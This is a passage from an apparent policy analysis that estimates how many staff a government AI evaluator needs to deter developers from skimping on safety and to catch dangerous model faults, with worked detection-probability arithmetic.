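Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, did not find this effect in a model with several competing specialist firms. In that model, a minimum safety level raised safety investment whether it applied to the developer or to the specialists, although strict rules cut profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to how the earlier model handles costs, competition and bargaining. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

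Both models assume that companies obey the rules, so neither covers the case where an evaluator is too small to enforce them. But testing only the companies that build products from frontier models could backfire, which is a reason not to use a small staff that way. There are also thousands of those companies and few frontier developers, so the developers are the only group that a small staff could hope to cover.

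### Enough to deter, or enough to find the fault?

The eight evaluators in the invented example are enough to deter skimping, but they would miss most dangerous faults. A release has a 50% chance of being tested, and a test has a 40% chance of finding a fault that is present, so four out of five faults get through. Testing still deters skimping because the sanction is five times the gain. But those odds are much more worrying if a careful developer has overlooked a way to get instructions for making anthrax.

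Testing each of the 24 releases once would take 16 people and find 40% of such faults. To find 95% of them, the evaluator would need six independent rounds of testing on each release, since 1 − 0.6<sup>6</sup> is about 0.95. That would take 144 tests a year and 96 people. If the rounds tended to miss the same faults, the evaluator would need more rounds and more people.

Few releases are dangerous enough to need six rounds of testing. If the evaluator tested only the six most capable models that thoroughly, it would need 24 people. Another six people could test a random half of the other 18 releases, which is enough to deter developers from skimping on those. That makes 30 people, about as many as the American centre seems to have. But if each test took 100 person-weeks, as it may at UK AISI, the same programme would need 100 people.

 

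An evaluator whose findings carry no penalties, such as UK AISI, should spend nearly all its time on the few models that could do the most harm, because testing a random selection of the less dangerous models would deter little.
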